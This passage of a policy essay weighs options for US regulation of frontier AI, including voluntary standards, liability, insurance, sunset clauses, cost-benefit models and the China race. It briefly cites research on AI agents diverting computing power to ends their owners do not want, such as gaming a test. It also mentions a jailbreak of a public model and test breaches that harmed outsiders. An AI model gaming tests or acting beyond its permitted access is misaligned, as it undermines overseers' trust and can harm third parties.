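Companies follow accounting standards because securities law requires them to publish audited accounts to sell shares to the public. Without a similar law, companies could ignore an AI standards board. Auditors can also check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but there is no settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. An auditor could confirm that an AI company had run every test in the standard without learning whether those tests would find a serious danger.

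### Voluntary standards

NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, already publishes technical standards that companies usually don't have to follow. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline for AI legislation that would rely partly on NIST's standards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked that part because it thinks NIST can spread good practice without the usual drawbacks of regulation. NIST works with companies, revises its guidance often and publishes standards that businesses are usually keen to adopt. An unwise voluntary standard does less harm than an unwise mandatory one because a company with a better idea can use that idea instead.

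Cato's analysts worry that this would turn into an "FDA for AI". Cantwell's introduction says developers shouldn't release a covered model before an independent audit, but her later section on audits doesn't clearly require one before release. A mandatory NIST standard combined with an audit before release would be close to licensing. Cato's analysts also think detailed disclosure rules would hurt smaller companies most.

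A light law might also be easier to pass. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a Trump veto gives Congress a reason to write one. This is a good argument about what can become law in 2027, but it doesn't show that a light law would be enough.

A voluntary standard might well have prevented Anthropic's breaches, since the company had every reason to follow a free checklist for keeping its test machines offline. Voluntary standards work much less well when safety is expensive or delays a release, because companies that follow them then fall behind those that don't.

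Senator Warner made a similar objection to the voluntary cybersecurity programme in Trump's June order. He told Bessent that relying only on volunteers would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has increased pressure on frontier developers by giving them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Unless it also sets a common standard, companies could still choose lenient auditors, as they can under the accord.

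Congress could give AI developers a legal incentive to follow voluntary standards. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits if hackers steal its data. A federal law could offer a similar defence to AI developers that follow recognised standards. But this would only motivate a company that expected to lose in court without it, so it would work best alongside stronger liability.

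### Liability and compulsory insurance

Congress could make developers pay for certain kinds of harm even when nobody can prove they were careless. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would do something like this. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released it in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face would presumably have had a strong claim against OpenAI, but a hospital might not have one if a criminal had deliberately told a model to attack it.

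In the earlier example, liability alone gave the $10 billion developer no financial reason to spend $200 million on removing a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. Suppose Congress also required it to buy $30 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be about $300 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. Spending the $200 million would then save the developer about $400 million, which is the premium plus the $100 million it expected to lose itself.

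Compulsory insurance would help even if it covered only a small part of the worst case. No official would decide whether a model was good enough, so a president would have less power to abuse. Congress would have to decide which harms must be insured and for how much, but it wouldn't have to choose technical tests.

Premiums would give developers a reason to be careful, however, only if the insurer could tell which developers were safer and charged them less. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, succeeded in both inspecting and insuring boilers, but boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn what went wrong. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

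Nuclear power suggests that there are also limits to how much insurers will cover. When Congress set nuclear liability rules in 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. Today each plant has to carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the reactor owners share the cost up to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability there and leaves Congress to decide who pays for the rest.

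If Congress required developers to carry more insurance than insurers would sell, developers couldn't legally operate, and insurers would in effect be refusing them licences. The largest companies might be able to set aside their own money instead, but smaller developers couldn't. Congress could require less insurance, but the public would then carry more of the risk.

### Would these measures become an obstacle?

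Ramzanali and Lenhart think the United States has relied on partial measures for too long. They borrow the software term "technical debt," which the programmer Ward Cunningham used in 1992 for the shortcuts engineers take to finish a product on time. Each shortcut makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

Ramzanali and Lenhart see "regulatory debt" when the government regulates new technology with laws written for other purposes. AI companies depend on personal data and cloud computing, and sell their models through app stores and search engines. Congress never settled the privacy and competition problems in those markets, so a law about frontier models alone would leave many of the underlying problems in place. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to require safety tests, protect data and encourage competition. They concede that any one partial measure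 may be better than nothing.

FINRA depends on the SEC, and an accounting-style board would need a law behind it. Both facts support their argument. Several options in this section look inexpensive because they rely on somebody else for enforcement.

But Congress can't test an agency before creating it, whereas programmers can test a rebuilt system before anyone uses it. An agency for safety, privacy and competition would also have far more power than one for frontier models, and far more industries would lobby against it. Creating it would require the votes of Republicans who are unsure about even a small office. A partial measure can also make later laws better, since Congress would learn from incident reports what an agency most needed to do.

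The debt argument is therefore a good reason to check that each measure has someone to enforce it, but a weaker reason to wait for a complete system.

### Could an agency be easier to correct?

The other way to find a middle ground is to create an agency but make its mistakes easier to undo.

#### Expiry dates

An agency with an expiry date ends unless Congress renews it, while an ordinary agency continues by default. An expiry date can therefore remove a power that both parties have come to regret. In 1978, for example, Congress passed a law creating independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior officials, and the law had to be renewed every few years. Congress let it expire in 1999, after Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Bill Clinton.

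Often, though, renewal becomes routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress stopped that programme in 2015, when the power was about to expire, but only after a leak had made it public. A deadline does little good unless legislators have new information when it arrives.

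An expiry date can also have almost no effect. Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authorisation expire in 2013 but kept funding it, and the commission carried on for years. Something similar could happen to CAISI. The Russian newspaper article *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that a bill by Representative Obernolte would give the office $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would set an end date for the money, but not necessarily for the office's powers.

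The opposite danger is that useful powers lapse when people most need them. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took six weeks to restore it. The chemical security programme's authority also expired. If an AI agency's powers lapsed during a serious incident, companies could stop answering its questions that day. Its best staff might leave months earlier if they doubted Congress would renew it.

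The FDA's fees show how Congress could reduce this danger. They have expired every five years since 1992, and Congress has renewed them each time, partly because drug companies want the faster reviews that the fees pay for. In 2007, three years after Vioxx left the market, the renewal also gave the FDA more power to require safety studies of drugs already approved. But the FDA negotiates the terms with industry before each renewal, so companies get regular chances to ask for something in return.

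Congress could give AI companies a similar reason to want renewal by making any override of state laws expire on the same day as the agency's powers. The companies would then face state rules again if they helped end the agency. Congress could also make incident reporting permanent and put the expiry date only on the power to block a model, the power a president could most easily abuse.

#### Narrow powers and later stages

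Congress could start by giving an office one or two powers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Department of Homeland Security would receive incident reports within 15 days and could order shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast. The department would have no general authority over what AI companies build. Such a narrow law would limit the damage a bad official could do, but it would also do less about dangers its drafters hadn't foreseen.

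A law can instead add powers in stages, and the order matters. Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests and add the power to block a model once the testers had some experience. The SAFE AI Act would do nearly the reverse, letting the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. That would protect the public sooner, but the secretary would hold the strongest power during those 18 months with fewer standards to apply than later.

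Someone also has to decide when the next stage begins. A fixed date might arrive before the agency has hired its testers. An agency that judged its own readiness would have a reason to declare itself ready, and a future Congress might never vote on the matter. Congress could set a date that would be delayed if the GAO found that the agency couldn't yet repeat its main tests reliably.

#### Outside review

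The GAO could also review the agency's decisions every two years, which would require access to confidential test results. Because congressional hearings tend to focus on disasters, the GAO would have to examine useful models the agency had delayed as well as dangerous ones it had missed. It would probably need to hire more AI experts, though far fewer than the agency.

Reviews like this are often ignored. If the GAO had to publish one six months before the agency's powers expired, legislators would have evidence when they had to vote.

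## How can the two kinds of harm be weighed?

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) argued for comparing real institutions with alternatives that could actually exist, rather than with an ideal. He criticized what he called the "nirvana approach", in which people notice that an existing arrangement falls short of an ideal and conclude that a replacement would be better, without asking how far the replacement would fall short too.

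He thought the nirvana approach encouraged three errors, and both sides of the AI debate can make all of them.

| Error | How a supporter of an agency makes it | How an opponent makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The grass is always greener | AI companies failed to prevent the 2026 breaches, so a regulator would have prevented them | The FDA delayed good drugs, so states and courts would handle AI better |
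| There is a free lunch | Safety reviews won't hold up any useful models | Doing nothing costs nothing, even though officials shut down Fable without an AI statute |
| People could be different | Officials will stand up to a president who can fire them | Companies will keep pausing for safety when nobody is watching |

Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that even Demsetz's 1967 essay on property rights is a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

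The warning also applies to economic arguments for regulation. A developer that can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster has too little reason to prevent one. A perfect regulator could therefore help, but any agency Congress created would be imperfect. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) argues more generally that legislators and regulators have interests of their own, so finding a market failure isn't enough by itself to justify regulation.

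### A simple model

To compare two flawed arrangements, it helps to separate the things people disagree about:

- p is the chance of a catastrophe in any one year if Congress creates no agency.
- L is the cost of that catastrophe.
- q is the chance that the agency turns out to be badly built.
- r is the share of the risk that the agency removes.
- C is the agency's yearly cost, including the benefits people lose when it delays or blocks a good model.

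A good agency and a bad one have different values of r and C. The agency is worth having if

p × L × [(1 − q) × r(good) + q × r(bad)] > (1 − q) × C(good) + q × C(bad)

The left side is the expected harm the agency would prevent, and the right side is the expected harm it would do. Because p accounts for what the states, the courts and the president would do, r has to be lower for a law that cancels useful state rules.

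The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion. A well-built agency would reduce the risk by 20% and cost $1 billion a year. A badly built one would cost $5 billion a year and increase the risk by 5%, because companies and the public would assume someone was in charge and relax.

If p is 4%, the expected loss without an agency is $40 billion a year. A good agency would prevent $8 billion of that at a cost of $1 billion, for a net gain of $7 billion. A bad one would add $2 billion of expected harm and cost $5 billion, for a net loss of $7 billion. If the two are equally likely, the agency breaks even on average. It gains an average of $2.8 billion a year if q is 30% and loses the same amount if q is 70%.

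| Chance that the agency is badly built | Yearly risk of catastrophe needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 30% | About 1.8% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 70% | About 15% |
| 80% or more | No risk is high enough |

The last row reflects a threshold at q = 80%, where the harm a bad agency might do to safety exactly offsets the good a well-built one might do. Above 80%, the agency makes a catastrophe more likely on average, so the more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case against creating the agency.

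### Where the two sides disagree

Two people can oppose the same bill for largely unrelated reasons. In 2023 Ted Cruz worried mainly about q, since he thought Congress knew too little to write a good law. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is making a claim about p. Better drafting might persuade someone with Cruz's objection, but the other opponent would need to see evidence of danger.

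Much also depends on whether a bad agency would add risk or just reduce it less than hoped. If it removed 5% of the risk instead of adding 5%, then at p = 4% the agency would be worth having as long as q was below 70%, up from 50%. Critics who list ways an agency could go wrong often don't specify which outcome they expect.

The cost of delay could easily be much higher than in the example. If new models bring $60 billion of benefits a year, a bad agency that delays those benefits by a month each year accounts for the example's whole $5 billion. If the benefits were $600 billion, the same delay would cost $50 billion, and at q = 50% the yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be 34% for the agency to break even. But models that valuable would probably also be capable of more harm, so people who use a high C should consider a higher p or L as well.

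#### Some published estimates

For one kind of catastrophe, the invented estimates can be compared with estimates from a survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports how 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

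The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By their estimate, these two safeguards together would cut the risk by about two-thirds, far more than the 20% in the invented example. An AI agency couldn't be credited with the whole reduction, though, because Congress could require DNA screening without one.

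*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the cost of this kind of risk. It assumes that AI helps many more science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them. Under that assumption, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. GovAI's online summary instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

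If the expected loss were $100 billion a year, the agency in the example would produce a net gain of $4.5 billion a year at q = 50% but a net loss of $1.3 billion at q = 70%. So even a danger two and a half times as large as the one invented for the example wouldn't justify an agency that Congress was quite likely to build badly. The $100 billion figure also depends on AI giving amateurs a great deal of help, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no sign of that.

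### What the model leaves out

**Extinction.** The harm of human extinction is hard to quantify, and some people would say that L is infinite. If it is, harms such as delayed products stop mattering, and the only question is whether the agency reduces the risk on average. In the example, the agency would be worth creating despite any such harms if q were below 80%, and would be a terrible idea if q were above it. Fear of extinction therefore isn't automatically an argument for an agency, because it also makes false reassurance much more worrying.

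**Who bears the losses.** The model adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. The companies and their customers would bear much of the loss from delay, while the victims of a catastrophe might never have used AI or might live abroad. Someone who thinks it is worse to impose harm on strangers than to withhold a benefit could count each dollar of loss from a catastrophe twice. The break-even risk at q = 50% would then fall from 4% to 2%. Delay can also have innocent victims, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped discover.

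If 40% of the risk came from foreign developers beyond the reach of American law, an agency would have to remove a third of the other 60% to reach the example's 20% reduction in total risk.

The conditions that make AI dangerous may also make it hard to regulate. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect effective AI regulation to be unusually difficult, even compared with earlier attempts to regulate new technologies, many of which didn't go well.

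The averages of p and q can't settle the question alone, because the answer also depends on whether p and q rise together. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the calm one, p is 1% and q is 30%. In the dangerous one, p is 7%, and q is 70% because AI changes too fast for Congress to understand. The averages are still 4% and 50%, where the agency seemed to break even, but it now loses $1.5 billion a year. If danger instead made Congress more careful, so that q was 30% in the dangerous future and 70% in the calm one, the agency would gain $1.5 billion a year.

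### The value of waiting

Congress could wait a few years and learn more before deciding whether to create an agency. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a similar choice, whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Waiting leaves the option to build, while building destroys the wilderness for good. Waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

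The invented figures show how large this can be. If p = 4%, q = 30% and Congress could never close the agency, creating it now would bring an expected gain of $28 billion over ten years. If Congress instead waited a year, learned for certain whether the agency's design was good, and created it only if it was, there would be a 70% chance of nine years with a good agency. The expected gain would then be $44.1 billion, so it would be better to wait, even though the agency is worth having today.

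But if Congress could close a bad agency after its first year, creating the agency now would be worth $46.9 billion, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting comes almost entirely from the risk that Congress would be unable to close a bad agency.

It is hard to predict how easily Congress could reverse a decision to create an AI agency. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, an opinion piece in Faster, Please!, complains that some laws survive for decades after their drawbacks become obvious, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, which has required federal environmental reviews since 1970. Congress would usually need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature to close an AI agency, unless the law creating it included an expiry date. Still, Congress has abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, and it stopped funding its own Office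 of Technology Assessment.

#### Why the argument cuts both ways

A catastrophe is harder to reverse than the creation of an agency. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two opposing effects. Money spent complying with a policy can't be recovered if the policy turns out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to wait. Environmental damage can also be permanent, which is a reason to act early, sometimes even when an ordinary cost-benefit calculation rejects the policy. Which effect matters more depends on what is uncertain and how uncertain it is.

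For AI, the permanent harms would include deaths and the release of dangerous model weights that nobody can take back. At a 4% yearly risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 34%. A good agency would lower that to about 28%. Delaying the agency by one year would add less than a percentage point to the ten-year risk, while delaying it by ten years would add about six.

The case for waiting also depends on Congress learning something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Congress will learn about AI regulation from the EU's AI Office, the state laws and CAISI without creating an agency. But it may learn much less about whether an American AI agency could resist a president's pressure, because the best evidence would come from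 having one.

Governments don't automatically learn about dangers. The Australian government didn't know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. If Congress waits to decide on licensing, it has good reason to require incident reports in the meantime.

### Economic models of AI regulation

#### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast a society should adopt a technology that could speed up growth but might cause a disaster. In the paper's model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that switched can't switch back.

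In the paper's model, society starts out unsure whether the technology is harmful and becomes more confident that it is safe with every year that passes without a disaster. In the numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is harmful is 20%, and if it is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The 20% falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty.

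It is therefore best to start with the least dangerous industries and add the others later. If the old technology gives 2% growth a year and the new one gives 2.6%, it takes about 40 years for every industry to switch. If the new technology gives 3.8%, the switch takes longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that with such high growth, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

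Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage it causes. Different taxes for different industries would fix this in principle. If that isn't practical, a government can still help by barring the riskiest industries from using the technology until it has proved reasonably safe.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cause damage of one to five times the output of the industries using the technology, and that half of those industries couldn't switch back. They also assume a planner who wants what is best for everyone and knows roughly where the damage would occur, which rules out capture and political misuse (q is zero in the simple model). Their model has no foreign rival, and the 40 years refers to adoption across the economy, not to the release of a new AI model. They call the paper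 a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

#### Learning by using AI

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disagrees with their assumption that people learn about harm at the same rate however much they use the technology. If harm shows up only through real use, delaying adoption prevents people from learning about it, and faster adoption can be better.

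Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system is harmful. It brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, but if it is harmful it also does damage worth 4. Using it widely in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a cautious planner would refuse. But wide use also reveals whether the system is harmful. If it isn't, which has a 70% chance, the planner keeps it and gains another 1. This adds an expected value of 0.7, or 0.63 if the future counts for 10% less. With that discount, the total is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43, so the risk is worth taking.

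This works only if the planner can withdraw the system. If a harmful system had to stay in use for the second period, the total would be −0.38. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption is a reason for caution, but finds that limited early use can still be worthwhile for what the planner learns from it.

Frontier AI fits both accounts to some degree. OpenAI and Anthropic learned how their agents behave by testing models, including some they never released, although the tests themselves harmed outsiders. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak in a model that was already public, and Anthropic could turn that model off. A developer can't do that after publishing a model's weights, so Gans's argument is much weaker for downloadable models.

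In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology both through its use and as time passes. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how much a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes the cap as evidence comes in. This gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. It is also the only policy with this result that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the regulator needs broad discretion to keep changing the cap. In the model, it uses that discretion in society's interest, which critics of an AI agency doubt a real agency would do.

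#### Racing companies

One careful company may achieve little in a race with others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) considers three laboratories racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

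If a single laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because it requires audits but sets no limit on speed. Even making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing on safety would leave a 54% risk.

This is a strong argument for a rule that binds everyone if the model is roughly right. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan can't make the model reproduce its assumed speed when the risk at full speed is below about 12%. The model also assumes that everyone follows the common rule, but a foreign laboratory that ignored an American rule would be another rival that hadn't agreed to slow down.

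#### When a charge on AI could backfire

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) studies AI agents that divert computing power from useful work to something their owners don't want, such as gaming a test. Prices limit this a little, because useful AI work becomes more profitable as it becomes scarcer, and an agent that cares partly about profit then does more of it. But diversion also increases the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, and that risk makes useful work less attractive.

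In an economy with one industry, companies can invest too much in AI, and a small coordinated cut would help everyone. With two industries, the result can reverse, for example if one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which can push software agents back towards useful work. In Pinter's example, whether a small charge on AI makes people better or worse off depends on which industry it applies to.

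A regulator could therefore be right that companies are taking too much risk and still make things worse by taxing the wrong industry. Pinter estimated the size of these effects by asking AI models for plausible numbers, so the estimates are much less useful than the reasoning.

### Would Congress write a worse law after a disaster?

A common argument for acting now is that Congress will regulate AI eventually and writes better laws when it is calm than when it is frightened. Laws it may have written in fear include the one that created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks and the stricter drug law that followed thalidomide.

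Both laws drew on work that began before the panic, though. A national commission had proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, months before the attacks. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster saved a bill that was in trouble. A disaster often gives Congress the votes for something its members have already drafted, so preparing well may matter more than passing a law before the disaster.

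Some laws passed after disasters have also worked well. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created what became the FAA, which has helped make flying safer. But Congress doesn't always act after a disaster. It passed no general data security law after hackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

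The invented figures suggest that, for a true catastrophe, this argument is a much weaker reason to act early than preventing the disaster itself. If a disaster raised the chance of a badly built agency from 50% to 70%, that agency would lose $2.8 billion a year at p = 4%. The disaster would already have cost $1,000 billion.

The argument is stronger for a frightening incident that does little damage. Such incidents are probably much more common than catastrophes, and even a small one could easily lead to a bad law. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, sponsors hurried to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which probably wouldn't have covered that breach. But so far Congress hasn't passed that bill or any other law on frontier models.

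### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation also argue that if American companies have to slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them. In the simple model, this would add to C, or raise p if Chinese developers turned out to be less careful, and the effect could be large. If losing the lead would cost the United States $500 billion, raising the yearly chance of losing it by 1.4 percentage points would cancel the $7 billion a year that a well-built agency gains at p = 4%.

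Whether an agency would do this depends on how long it delays companies and how far ahead they are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up, presumably because it develops more slowly. These are one group's judgements, and a small error could change the answer.

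On those figures, the China argument is strong against some proposals and weak against others:

- **The Sanders–Casar pause** would stop advanced development until a new agency had written its rules. That could easily take more than a year, so the United States could lose its whole lead.
- **Gottheimer's review** could delay a release by up to 60 days, which is between a quarter and a half of the estimated lead. But the company could presumably keep training its next model in the meantime, so the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next.
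- **Incident reports and security standards** would cost companies some staff time but would hardly delay their models. Better security might even protect the lead by making it harder for China to steal a model's weights.

An emergency order could last much longer than a review, but the government would use it only on a model it considered exceptionally dangerous. Releasing such a model to stay ahead of China might do the United States more harm than losing a few months.

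Chinese AI companies also face rules. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Those rules are partly about censorship, and they don't show that China would slow down if the United States did. But they make it harder to argue that simply having an approval process would make the United States lose the AI race to China. Access to advanced chips may matter more, and the Trump administration has already agreed to let Nvidia sell some of them to China.

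Safety may still conflict with keeping the lead. Gan examines whether a regulator could keep the risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. In his scenario, that is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a laboratory could do the safety research first and then develop its models at the original pace, with every stage arriving up to a year late. Because its computing power would have grown by then, the laboratory would need a smaller share for development and could use the rest for more safety research. This would cut the total risk from 75% to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years.

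Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. A regulator that promised both a strict limit on danger and a secure lead over China might not be able to deliver both.
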